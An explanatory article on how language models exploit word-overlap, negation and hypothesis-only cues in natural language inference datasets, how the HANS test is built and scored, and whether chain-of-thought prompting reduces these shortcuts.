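# Word-overlap, negation and hypothesis-only shortcuts in language models under chain-of-thought prompting

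## Natural language inference, its shortcuts and chain-of-thought prompting

Natural language inference (NLI) is a reading test for computer systems. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the system decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The three hypotheses below all go with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." They come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote the dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

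| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies and may be after a stick, but nothing in the premise settles either point. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

Researchers valued natural language inference (NLI) because entailment and contradiction are involved in every aspect of linguistic meaning, so a system that judged them well seemed certain to represent what sentences mean. That conclusion holds only if systems can't find the right label in an easier way, but in the large NLI datasets they can use several shortcuts.

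A cue is a surface feature of the input that often goes with one label without determining it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on the cue instead of the meaning. Word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis is one cue. The premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" but not "The lawyer advised the actor", although both hypotheses use only words from the premise. A system that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words gets the first pair right and the second wrong. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the test set HANS from template sentences of this kind, so that the overlap rule is right on half of them.

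Negation words are a cue for contradiction. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) give the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", a pair labeled contradiction. In another pair, the premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and the hypothesis is that the money "was still not enough to solve the problem". This pair is labeled neutral, so a system that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears gets it wrong.

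Some cues are in the hypothesis alone, so a reader who knows them can guess the label without seeing the premise. For example, the puppies in the table run "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this are a sign of the neutral label in crowd-written data. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that a simple text classifier with no access to the premise labelled about 67% of one large dataset and 53% of another correctly. Always giving the most frequent label would score about 35%.

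### How the cues entered the training sets

Those two datasets are the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs. Williams and colleagues repeated the procedure for MNLI with 387 annotators and collected about 433,000 pairs. Their premises came from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction.

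The labels themselves are sound. Both teams had four further annotators relabel a subset of the pairs, and the majority label matched the original writer's in more than 91% of cases. The trouble lies in how people write when they must produce three sentences quickly for each premise. To find the habits, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label, which is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

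$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\,p(class)}$$

Entailed hypotheses favoured generic words. Writers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses they added plausible details that were not in the premise, including adjectives such as "tall" or "sad", superlatives, reasons and purposes. For contradictions they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or a word such as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions themselves primed some of this, since the example about the two dogs already uses "animals" and "outdoors", drops a number and includes a clause of purpose.

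No single word accounts for much of a hypothesis-only classifier's success. In MNLI, each of the five words most indicative of contradiction occurs in at most 7.6% of the training hypotheses with that label. The classifier does well because it can combine many weak cues, including length. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words or punctuation marks) are neutral.

The word-overlap shortcut has a similar origin. The quickest way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of premise words, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are equally common, an SNLI hypothesis of this kind is entailed about 96% of the time. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those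 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could explain them by a negation cue and still keep the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers in this way would encourage the overlap shortcuts.

Until about 2020, the usual way to build an NLI system was to fine-tune a language model on such a set, adjusting its weights on the labelled pairs. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a review by Du, He and colleagues (2022), describes why this leads to shortcuts. Models pick up simple features early in standard training, and a test set from the same annotators contains the same cues, so the ordinary score does not reveal the problem. Cleaning the data afterwards is hard. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction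 containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a new cue for those labels.

### Why a prompted model may still carry the cues

A large language model is tested differently. Its developers first train it to predict text on a very large corpus (pretraining), and the user then describes the task in a prompt, without changing the weights. There are reasons to doubt that such a model is free of the SNLI and MNLI annotators' habits, even if it never trained on those datasets.

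*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes two biases that three families of models learn from pretraining text. Under the attestation bias, a model tends to affirm a hypothesis that its training data probably contained in some form, whatever the premise. Under the relative frequency bias, it judges entailment by how common the words are, which often indicates the right direction, as when the rarer "sprint" entails the more common "run". *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a general formal account in which a model follows a wrong association because it was more frequent in pretraining than the one the prompt supports. Neither bias comes from crowd workers, but the attestation bias has the same effect as a hypothesis-only shortcut, because the model answers without using the premise.

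Memorisation of test items is a less likely explanation. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two models from scratch and searched the training text for eight-token stretches of the test items. They flagged large parts of SNLI and MNLI, probably because the premises come from public sources, but almost nothing in HANS. The flagged items did not inflate the scores. This check would not detect an answering habit the model had learned from other text.

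Models can also encounter the cues more directly, through instruction data. After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on instructions and solved tasks of many kinds. If these tasks include SNLI or MNLI, the model has trained on the cues. Outsiders often cannot tell whether it has. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, list one OpenAI model as fine-tuned on human-labelled examples "from many tasks", and they note that exact information about the training data of closed models is not public.

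The user can also introduce the cues through exemplars, which are solved examples placed in the prompt, with or without written reasoning. Many researchers take their exemplars from MNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how this affected GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, on the word-overlap items of HANS, without written reasoning.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Accuracy where the answer is entailment | Accuracy where it is not |
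|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 83.8% |
| Three from MNLI | 93.3% | 38.7% |
| Taken from the diagnostic set itself | 86.3% | 90.3% |

Three ordinary MNLI pairs made a fairly cautious model answer "entailment" most of the time. The effect was far from universal. GPT-4 hardly changed (from 100.0% to 99.3% on the non-entailed items), and LLaMA2-Chat-7B, a small open model from Meta, improved from 40.0% to 75.3%. With only three random exemplars, a draw with more entailments than other labels might also push the answers toward "entailment", and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the cue itself. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a related result on HANS, where the model did distinctly better when the exemplars came from the same distribution as the test items, though this match seemed to matter less with greater size and more pretraining.

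Yuan and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts from pretraining outweigh the benefit of exemplars, because the model did worse even with exemplars from the diagnostic sets than with none. Their figures support this only in part. With those exemplars, the model did worse by 2 and 5 points on the non-entailed items of two stricter overlap tests, but it did better on every other measure in the comparison.

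### Prompting with and without written reasoning

In direct prompting, the model gives the label without writing out any reasoning. Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, prompted by an instruction or worked examples. Zero-shot CoT uses only the instruction. In few-shot CoT, the prompt includes worked examples with their reasoning written out, and the model continues in the same manner. The table shows the lawyer and actor example in all three forms, with wording simplified from the prompts of Yuan and colleagues and of Mueller and colleagues.

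| Form | Prompt | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Premise: The lawyer was advised by the actor. Hypothesis: The lawyer advised the actor. Is the hypothesis definitely true? Reply with yes or no only. | A single word |
| Zero-shot CoT | Premise: The lawyer was advised by the actor. Hypothesis: The lawyer advised the actor. Is the hypothesis definitely true? Let's think step by step. Give your analysis, then your answer. | An analysis of the model's own design, then the answer |
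| Few-shot CoT | Premise: Two dogs are running through a field. Hypothesis: There are animals outdoors. Reasoning: Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. The answer is yes. *(More solved pairs follow.)* Premise: The lawyer was advised by the actor. Hypothesis: The lawyer advised the actor. Reasoning: | An analysis modelled on the solved pairs, then the answer |

Direct prompts may also contain exemplars, with answers but no reasoning. Switching from a direct prompt without exemplars to few-shot CoT adds both exemplars and reasoning, and either could cause a gain or a loss. The reasoning in CoT exemplars also varies. Mueller and colleagues used eight MNLI exemplars whose reasoning names grammatical roles ("Regulations is the agent of both sentences"), which is much more specific guidance than a general instruction to think.

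Written reasoning can affect the label because a language model produces its output one token at a time. Yuan and colleagues write the probability of an output as a product with one factor per token, and each factor depends on the prompt, the sentence pair and all the tokens already written. Under direct prompting the output is only the label. Under CoT it is an analysis *r* followed by a label *l*, so for a prompt *P* and a sentence pair *x* the product splits into two parts:

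$$p(r, l \mid P, x) = p(r \mid P, x) \cdot p(l \mid P, x, r)$$

In the second part, the model predicts the label from the premise, the hypothesis and its own analysis. The analysis may work out who advised whom, which puts the deciding fact just before the answer, or it may only note that the two sentences share their words, which repeats the word-overlap cue there. The mechanism doesn't determine which will happen, and the two main studies disagree. Yuan and colleagues conclude that CoT notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, while Mueller and colleagues conclude that it can significantly increase it.

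Developers train a reasoning model to produce a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. This makes it harder to tell what the reasoning contributes. If a newer model writes out its reasoning and scores better on HANS than an older one, the gain may come from the reasoning, or the newer model may simply be larger or better trained. Scores can rise without any reasoning. Madaan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 models of three sizes choose among answer letters, with no room for analysis, and accuracy on SNLI, MNLI and HANS grew with size. However, Yuan and colleagues found that larger LLaMA2-Chat models were more prone to shortcuts under direct prompting.

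The cleanest test keeps the weights fixed and varies only the reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) runs this test on 40 open reasoning models, comparing most of them with thinking switched on and off. In 30 of them, thinking shifted the interpretation of "some" and "or" towards the literal sense. The paper mainly studies those two words, not the overlap shortcuts. Most published tests of the shortcuts used models released between 2022 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5, early GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2, so their scores do not measure what the models of late 2026 can do.

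## How HANS is built and how to read its scores

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests three versions of the word-overlap shortcut, each a special case of the one before. A system using the broadest version, the lexical overlap rule from the previous section, answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. Under the subsequence shortcut, it gives that answer only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. Under the constituent shortcut, that stretch must also be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. The pairs below come from McCoy and colleagues.

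| Shortcut | A pair where "entailment" is right | A pair where "entailment" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
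| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

In the second row, the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent in the premise but do not form a grammatical unit, because the subject of "danced" is "the senator near the lawyer". In the third row, "the actor slept" is a whole clause, and the label depends on the word in front of it. "Before" implies that the actor slept, while "if" leaves that open.

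For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed.

The vocabulary is small and chosen so that nearly any noun makes sense as the subject or object of the verbs. A model therefore cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Each verb also appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every construction that its templates require, so a model trained on MNLI has seen "believed" followed by a clause as well as by a noun. No item fits a narrower shortcut than the one it tests. A model that follows only the constituent shortcut should fail only on the constituent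 items.

### The original results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN uses each sentence's parse tree. BERT, then state of the art, was the only pretrained one. Each cell in the table gives three figures, for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order.

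| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS, entailed items | HANS, non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time, as a system following the overlap shortcuts would. BERT scored highest on MNLI but far below chance on the non-entailed half of HANS. Its errors did not match the nesting of the shortcuts very well, since it did worse on subsequence items than on constituent items. The subsequence templates may be harder, or BERT may follow the broader rule and make exceptions for some clauses.

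BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although the same pretrained model does well at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling the two apart. Ignorance of grammar is therefore a poor explanation for its scores. McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to MNLI, which does little to train a model to use the grammatical information it already has. *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) supports this explanation. It found no syntactic shortcuts in the internal layers of the pretrained model. The shortcuts emerged during fine-tuning, although the model retained information relevant to the task. The 2019 scores are thus a poor guide to a prompted model that has never trained on MNLI.

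People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors follow a different pattern from the models' errors. McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and excluded the 105 who missed any of ten easy control items. The remaining 95 averaged 76% on HANS, while Mechanical Turk workers in another study averaged 92% on MNLI. The HANS workers spent about nine seconds on each item and were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed pairs (77%). Someone relying on word overlap would have done much better on the entailed pairs. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97% on a smaller sample, which suggests that careful readers would agree with most of the labels.

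### Separating skill from a habit of answering

The table above reports label-split accuracy, which is accuracy calculated separately for the entailed and the non-entailed items:

$$A_E = \frac{\text{entailed items with the answer "entailment"}}{\text{all entailed items}}$$

$$A_N = \frac{\text{non-entailed items with the answer "non-entailment"}}{\text{all non-entailed items}}$$

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

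$$BA = \frac{A_E + A_N}{2}$$

It is 50% for a model that ignores the sentences, however often that model answers "entailment". The frequency of that answer is a separate quantity, the entailment rate. On a test like HANS, with equal numbers of both labels and a valid answer to every item, it is:

$$R = \frac{A_E + (1 - A_N)}{2}$$

BERT's original results average 55% balanced accuracy and a 93% entailment rate across the three shortcuts. The other three models have balanced accuracies of 50% or 51%.

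In the entailed half of HANS the shortcut and the correct rule give the same answer, so researchers often look only at the other half. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), for instance, treats the non-entailed items as the real challenge set. This is reasonable for models fine-tuned on MNLI, which score near 100% on the entailed items anyway. With prompted models it can mislead. Imagine a model that always answers "entailment" under direct prompting, and two possible results after someone adds an instruction to reason:

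| | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | Balanced accuracy | Entailment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| With reasoning, result A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| With reasoning, result B | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The non-entailment score rises by 50 points in both cases. In result A the model could be tossing a coin. It no longer follows the overlap shortcut, but it is no better at telling which hypotheses follow from their premises. In result B it recognises half of the false entailments and loses none of the true ones. The formulas combine into an equation that separates the two effects:

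$$A_N = BA - R + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The non-entailment score can rise because balanced accuracy rises or because the model answers "entailment" less often, and it can fall for the opposite reasons. In the previous section's comparison of GPT-3.5-Turbo with and without three MNLI exemplars, the score on non-entailed items fell by 45 points. Lower balanced accuracy accounted for only 11 of those points, and a higher rate of "entailment" answers accounted for the other 34.

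The same check is useful for single templates. BERT's 39% on non-entailed conjunctions (such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", so "The presidents saw the tourists") is less of a success than it looks, because BERT got only 77% of the entailed conjunctions among the lexical overlap items, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. It did better on clauses after a preposition or conjunction, with a balanced accuracy of 75%. It accepted all the entailed cases, such as those with "because", and rejected half of the non-entailed ones, such as those with "unless".

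A model's habit of favoring one answer can still affect its balanced accuracy. For example, a model might give "entailment" a probability of 0.95 on every entailed item and 0.70 on every non-entailed one. The probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model answers "entailment" every time and has a balanced accuracy of 50%. If a change of prompt lowers both probabilities by 0.30, to 0.65 and 0.40, balanced accuracy rises to 100% although the model distinguishes the items no better than before. Researchers can detect this by scoring the probabilities at many cut-off points, as *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* does in one of its analyses. A rise in balanced accuracy shows that the answers improved, but it doesn't by itself show that the model understands more.

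### How far training can move the scores

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether better training data would help the models do well on HANS. They used the same 30 templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, none of which appear in the test set. They added these to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% in every category, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, many of which are impossible to judge without word order.

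A model could get these scores by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the training data. BERT handled new adverbs at the start of a sentence correctly, labelling a statement as entailed after "certainly" and as non-entailed after "probably". But when the training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, it got 0% of the entailed passives right. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment", which is another shortcut.

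BERT was also tested on a separate set of comparisons with a different vocabulary, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On non-entailed pairs, the extra training on HANS-like examples raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So some of what BERT learned from the templates carried over to other sentences, mostly short ones like those in HANS. A high score on HANS is weak evidence of general ability for any model that has trained on similar items.

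Scores also vary by chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. Their HANS scores were also fairly consistent for five of the six combinations of shortcut and label, but accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items ranged from 5% to 55%. The table lists the five templates in that category, with the single BERT model from the original experiment for comparison.

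| Premise → hypothesis (not entailed) | Original BERT | Range over 100 runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 0–66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 25% | 4–76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 18% | 9–67% | 33% |
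| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 12–72% | 45% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 0–4% | 1% |

Scores varied most in this category, but it was not the hardest. The mean was 28%, compared with 5% for non-entailed subsequence items, where no run scored above 14%. The standard deviation was 12 points, so two runs of the same training recipe would typically differ by about 17 points. Comparing two fine-tuned models on these items therefore means little unless each has been fine-tuned several times. Comparing two prompts on one model avoids this problem because the weights stay the same.

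### From three labels to two

HANS merges two of MNLI's three labels, neutral and contradiction, into a single "non-entailment" label, leaving entailment as the other. McCoy and colleagues merged them because they often could not tell which of the two applied. For example, if the premise is "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral, because each may have helped the other. But a listener would normally assume that the help went only one way, and many annotators would mark a contradiction.

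"Right for the Wrong Reasons" scored a three-label model by taking its most probable label, then counting neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. The alternative is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities before comparing them with entailment. For a model that gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, the first method yields "entailment" and the second "non-entailment". The choice made little difference because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. Training on merged labels from the start also gave similar results.

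The first method remains common. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) uses it on HANS, and *Sources of Hallucination* asks prompted models to choose among entailment, neutral and contradiction, then merges the last two. The number of options changes the score that guessing earns on each half of HANS. A model that picks at random between "yes" and "no" scores 50% on both halves, while one that picks at random among three labels scores 33% on the entailed half and 67% on the non-entailed half. Its balanced accuracy is still 50%, but its score on the non-entailed items alone would look like a gain of 17 points. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses both formats, with a three-way question for MNLI and a yes-or-no question for RTE, another inference dataset.

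The wording of the question can also change which answer is correct. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) lists several instructions for the same task, including "is it guaranteed true that" and "Are we justified in saying that". The HANS premise "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not guarantee that the artists saw the authors, but a reasonable person might feel justified in saying they did. Using "definitely true" in the prompt matches the HANS labels better than using "true", but it may also make a model less likely to answer "entailment" on any item.

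The effect of a question's wording on accuracy is hard to predict from how strict the words are. In *The language of prompting* (2023), two about equally strict questions, "must you assume that" and "must the claim … be correct", gave 50.0% and 68.0% accuracy in one test configuration. Two other phrasings, with "might" in place of "must", gave 53.2% and 74.4%.

There is preliminary evidence that a prompt's instructions can affect HANS scores. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on a few RTE examples and then tested it on HANS. Sensible instructions and irrelevant text gave similar results. Misleading instructions, which ask for a different task, gave worse results, with the largest drop on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. If a study changes the question and adds reasoning at the same time, its results therefore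 can't show which change affected the score.

### Items whose label is open to dispute

Merging neutral and contradiction settles disputes between those two labels, but not disputes about whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The most doubtful items come from a template whose verb can take either a noun or a clause. For example, HANS pairs the premise "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with the hypothesis "The managers heard the secretary". The label is non-entailment because the managers may have heard the news from someone else.

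The answer is less clear with other verbs of this kind. Take the premise "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" and the hypothesis "The judge knew the lawyer". Strictly, the hypothesis doesn't follow, because the judge may have read about the thanks and never met the lawyer. But the premise most naturally describes a judge who at least knows who the lawyer is, and a reader who takes "knew" in that weak sense could defend "entailment". If a model answers "entailment", we can't tell from the label alone whether it used the meaning of the verb or only the word overlap.

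Before HANS, McCoy and Linzen ran a pilot on this one construction, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018), with the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed". They generated 200 pairs, showed each to three crowd workers, and kept the 88 where two workers agreed that the sentence made sense and that the hypothesis did not follow. This doesn't show that over half of the corresponding HANS items have doubtful labels, because the pilot built its sentences from fragments of MNLI and many were probably just odd. HANS uses cleaner sentences, but its 1,000 items of this type did not go through the same filter.

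This template can lower the overall score only slightly, because it supplies one fifth of the non-entailed subsequence items and one fifteenth of all non-entailed items. A model that answered "entailment" to every item from this template and got everything else right would score 80% on the non-entailed subsequence items, 93% on all non-entailed items and 97% in balanced accuracy.

Reported speech raises a similar question. "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not strictly entail that the lawyer saw the banker, but in conversation people often take such reports at face value. When the same items are tested with and without reasoning, a disputed label affects the comparison only if reasoning changes how the model reads the sentence, which is quite possible. Writing out an analysis may lead the model to the strict reading and raise its score, or to the everyday reading and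 lower it, without changing how much it relies on word overlap.

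## Word overlap when the model is only told to think step by step

Yuan and colleagues built Shortcut Suite, a collection of NLI tests, and ran it on eight language models to find out whether an instruction to reason weakens the overlap shortcuts. The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro. The open models were Meta's LLaMA2-Chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. The suite has 3,000 HANS items for each of the three overlap shortcuts, divided equally between the two labels and among the templates.

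The zero-shot CoT prompt contains the sentence pair and an instruction, but no exemplars. The instruction begins "Let's think step by step and make a 3-way decision" and includes explanations of entailment, contradiction and neutral. The model must then give a step-by-step analysis followed by one of these three labels. Neutral and contradiction both count as non-entailment, so random guessing would again score higher on the non-entailed items than on the entailed ones.

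Yuan and colleagues conclude that CoT notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, citing gains on non-entailed constituent items of 14.0 points for GPT-4 and 40.9 points for LLaMA2-Chat-13B. Of the two models, only GPT-4 improves when the entailed items are included.

### How many items the GPT models answered

The GPT models probably answered far fewer than 3,000 items per shortcut under CoT. All twelve of their zero-shot CoT scores on HANS match a whole number of correct answers out of 150, after rounding. For example, 61.3% is 92 out of 150. Only about one in seven percentages with one decimal place would match, so twelve matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. This suggests that the models answered 150 items per label, a tenth of the stated number. Several of the two models' direct-prompting scores do not fit this pattern, so those runs must have used a different number of items.

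A score near 61% on 150 items has a margin of error of about 8 points. Balanced accuracy averages two such scores, which narrows the margin. If the direct runs used all 1,500 items per label, a change in balanced accuracy has a margin of about 3 to 4 points for GPT-4 on the two harder shortcuts, and 5 to 6 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For models that answered every item under both prompts, the margin is at most about 2.5 points. Items from the same template resemble each other, so the true margins are probably wider.

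### Lexical overlap

In this table and the next two, the "Direct" and "CoT" columns give accuracy on entailed items first, then on non-entailed items. The last column is calculated from those scores because Yuan and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy.

| Model | Direct | CoT | Balanced accuracy, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0% | 94.0 / 100.0% | 98.4 → 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8% | 75.3 / 77.3% | 76.7 → 76.3% |
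| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7% | 68.0 / 94.6% | 89.5 → 81.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 76.9 / 40.0% | 71.2 / 46.0% | 58.5 → 58.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0 / 42.2% | 59.7 / 74.6% | 70.6 → 67.2% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 66.9 / 40.7% | 74.4 / 69.7% | 53.8 → 72.1% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75.4 / 41.7% | 82.9 / 32.0% | 58.6 → 57.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9 / 96.2% | 76.5 / 94.7% | 75.1 → 85.6% |

GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Mistral-7B rejected more than 96% of the false entailments without any reasoning, so CoT had almost no shortcut to remove. Gemini-Pro got worse with CoT, mostly because it rejected more of the true entailments.

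Two models clearly improved. LLaMA2-Chat-70B got better on both labels and gained 18 points of balanced accuracy, the largest gain in any of the three tables. Mistral-7B gained 11 points. Under direct prompting it had rejected nearly half of the true entailments, and CoT corrected many of these errors. Its score on non-entailed items, the usual measure of the shortcut, fell slightly.

### Subsequence

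| Model | Direct | CoT | Balanced accuracy, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.8 / 73.5% | 98.0 / 61.3% | 84.7 → 79.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.6 / 58.3% | 65.3 / 59.3% | 58.5 → 62.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 88.6 / 48.6% | 65.9 / 56.3% | 68.6 → 61.1% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 72.8 / 46.4% | 62.7 / 42.1% | 59.6 → 52.4% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.7 / 6.0% | 52.5 / 56.8% | 52.9 → 54.7% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 61.6 / 53.8% | 69.6 / 44.7% | 57.7 → 57.2% |
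| ChatGLM3-6B | 82.4 / 25.5% | 81.4 / 24.8% | 54.0 → 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.9 / 73.9% | 83.7 / 63.5% | 65.9 → 73.6% |

GPT-4 accepted more false entailments after reasoning than before. Its balanced accuracy fell by 5 points, slightly more than the margin of error. One possible cause is the disputed template from the previous section, with verbs such as "knew". A model that switched to the everyday reading of these verbs while reasoning could lose up to 20 points on the non-entailed items, and GPT-4 lost 12. Without scores for each template, we can't tell whether the loss came from this switch or from greater reliance on the shortcut.

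Two other models' non-entailed scores are misleading on their own. Gemini-Pro gained 8 points on the non-entailed items but lost 23 on the entailed ones, so its answers got worse overall. Mistral-7B lost 10 points on the non-entailed items but gained 26 on the entailed ones, so its answers got better overall.

### Constituent

| Model | Direct | CoT | Balanced accuracy, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
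| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 80.0% | 96.0 / 94.0% | 88.4 → 95.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.5 / 40.2% | 78.7 / 35.3% | 53.9 → 57.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 / 47.2% | 74.9 / 58.9% | 62.6 → 66.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 60.6 / 25.4% | 63.4 / 34.1% | 43.0 → 48.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 95.9 / 0.8% | 53.9 / 41.7% | 48.4 → 47.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 77.8 / 34.9% | 72.0 / 25.3% | 56.4 → 48.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 79.4 / 14.6% | 76.0 / 28.0% | 47.0 → 52.0% |
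| Mistral-7B | 48.8 / 75.9% | 71.2 / 58.4% | 62.4 → 64.8% |

This is the best evidence for Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. When GPT-4 was told to think step by step, its error rate on the non-entailed items fell from 20% to 6%, and its score on the entailed items hardly changed. The gain in balanced accuracy is well outside the margin of error. Five other models also improved, but three of them reached only 48% to 57%, close to chance.

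LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved differently, answering "entailment" to about 98% of all items under direct prompting and about 56% under CoT. Its accuracy fell 42.0 points on the entailed items and rose 40.9 points on the others, and its balanced accuracy stayed just below chance. The instruction to reason made the model answer "entailment" much less often but did not help it distinguish entailed items from the others.

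### The overall effect

Across the 24 comparisons in the three tables, balanced accuracy rises in 12 and falls in 12, with an average gain of 1.1 points. The non-entailed scores rise by an average of 5.3 points, but by only 0.1 points when LLaMA2-Chat-13B is excluded. On ordinary MNLI items, six of the eight models do better with CoT, and the average gain is 5.0 points. Those items have three labels, so the gains are not directly comparable, but they don't suggest that CoT helps most where the overlap shortcuts fail.

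In a signed review, Lituiev (2025), *Review of: "Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?"*, marked the claim about CoT simply as "Supported". He objected that Yuan and colleagues split the scores by label for the overlap shortcuts but not for their other tests, which prevents direct comparison. Yuan and colleagues also base their conclusion on those other tests, which include added negation words and changes of style. For the overlap shortcuts, the zero-shot results support the narrower claim that CoT helped most models on constituent items, helped a few on the other two types, and made several worse.

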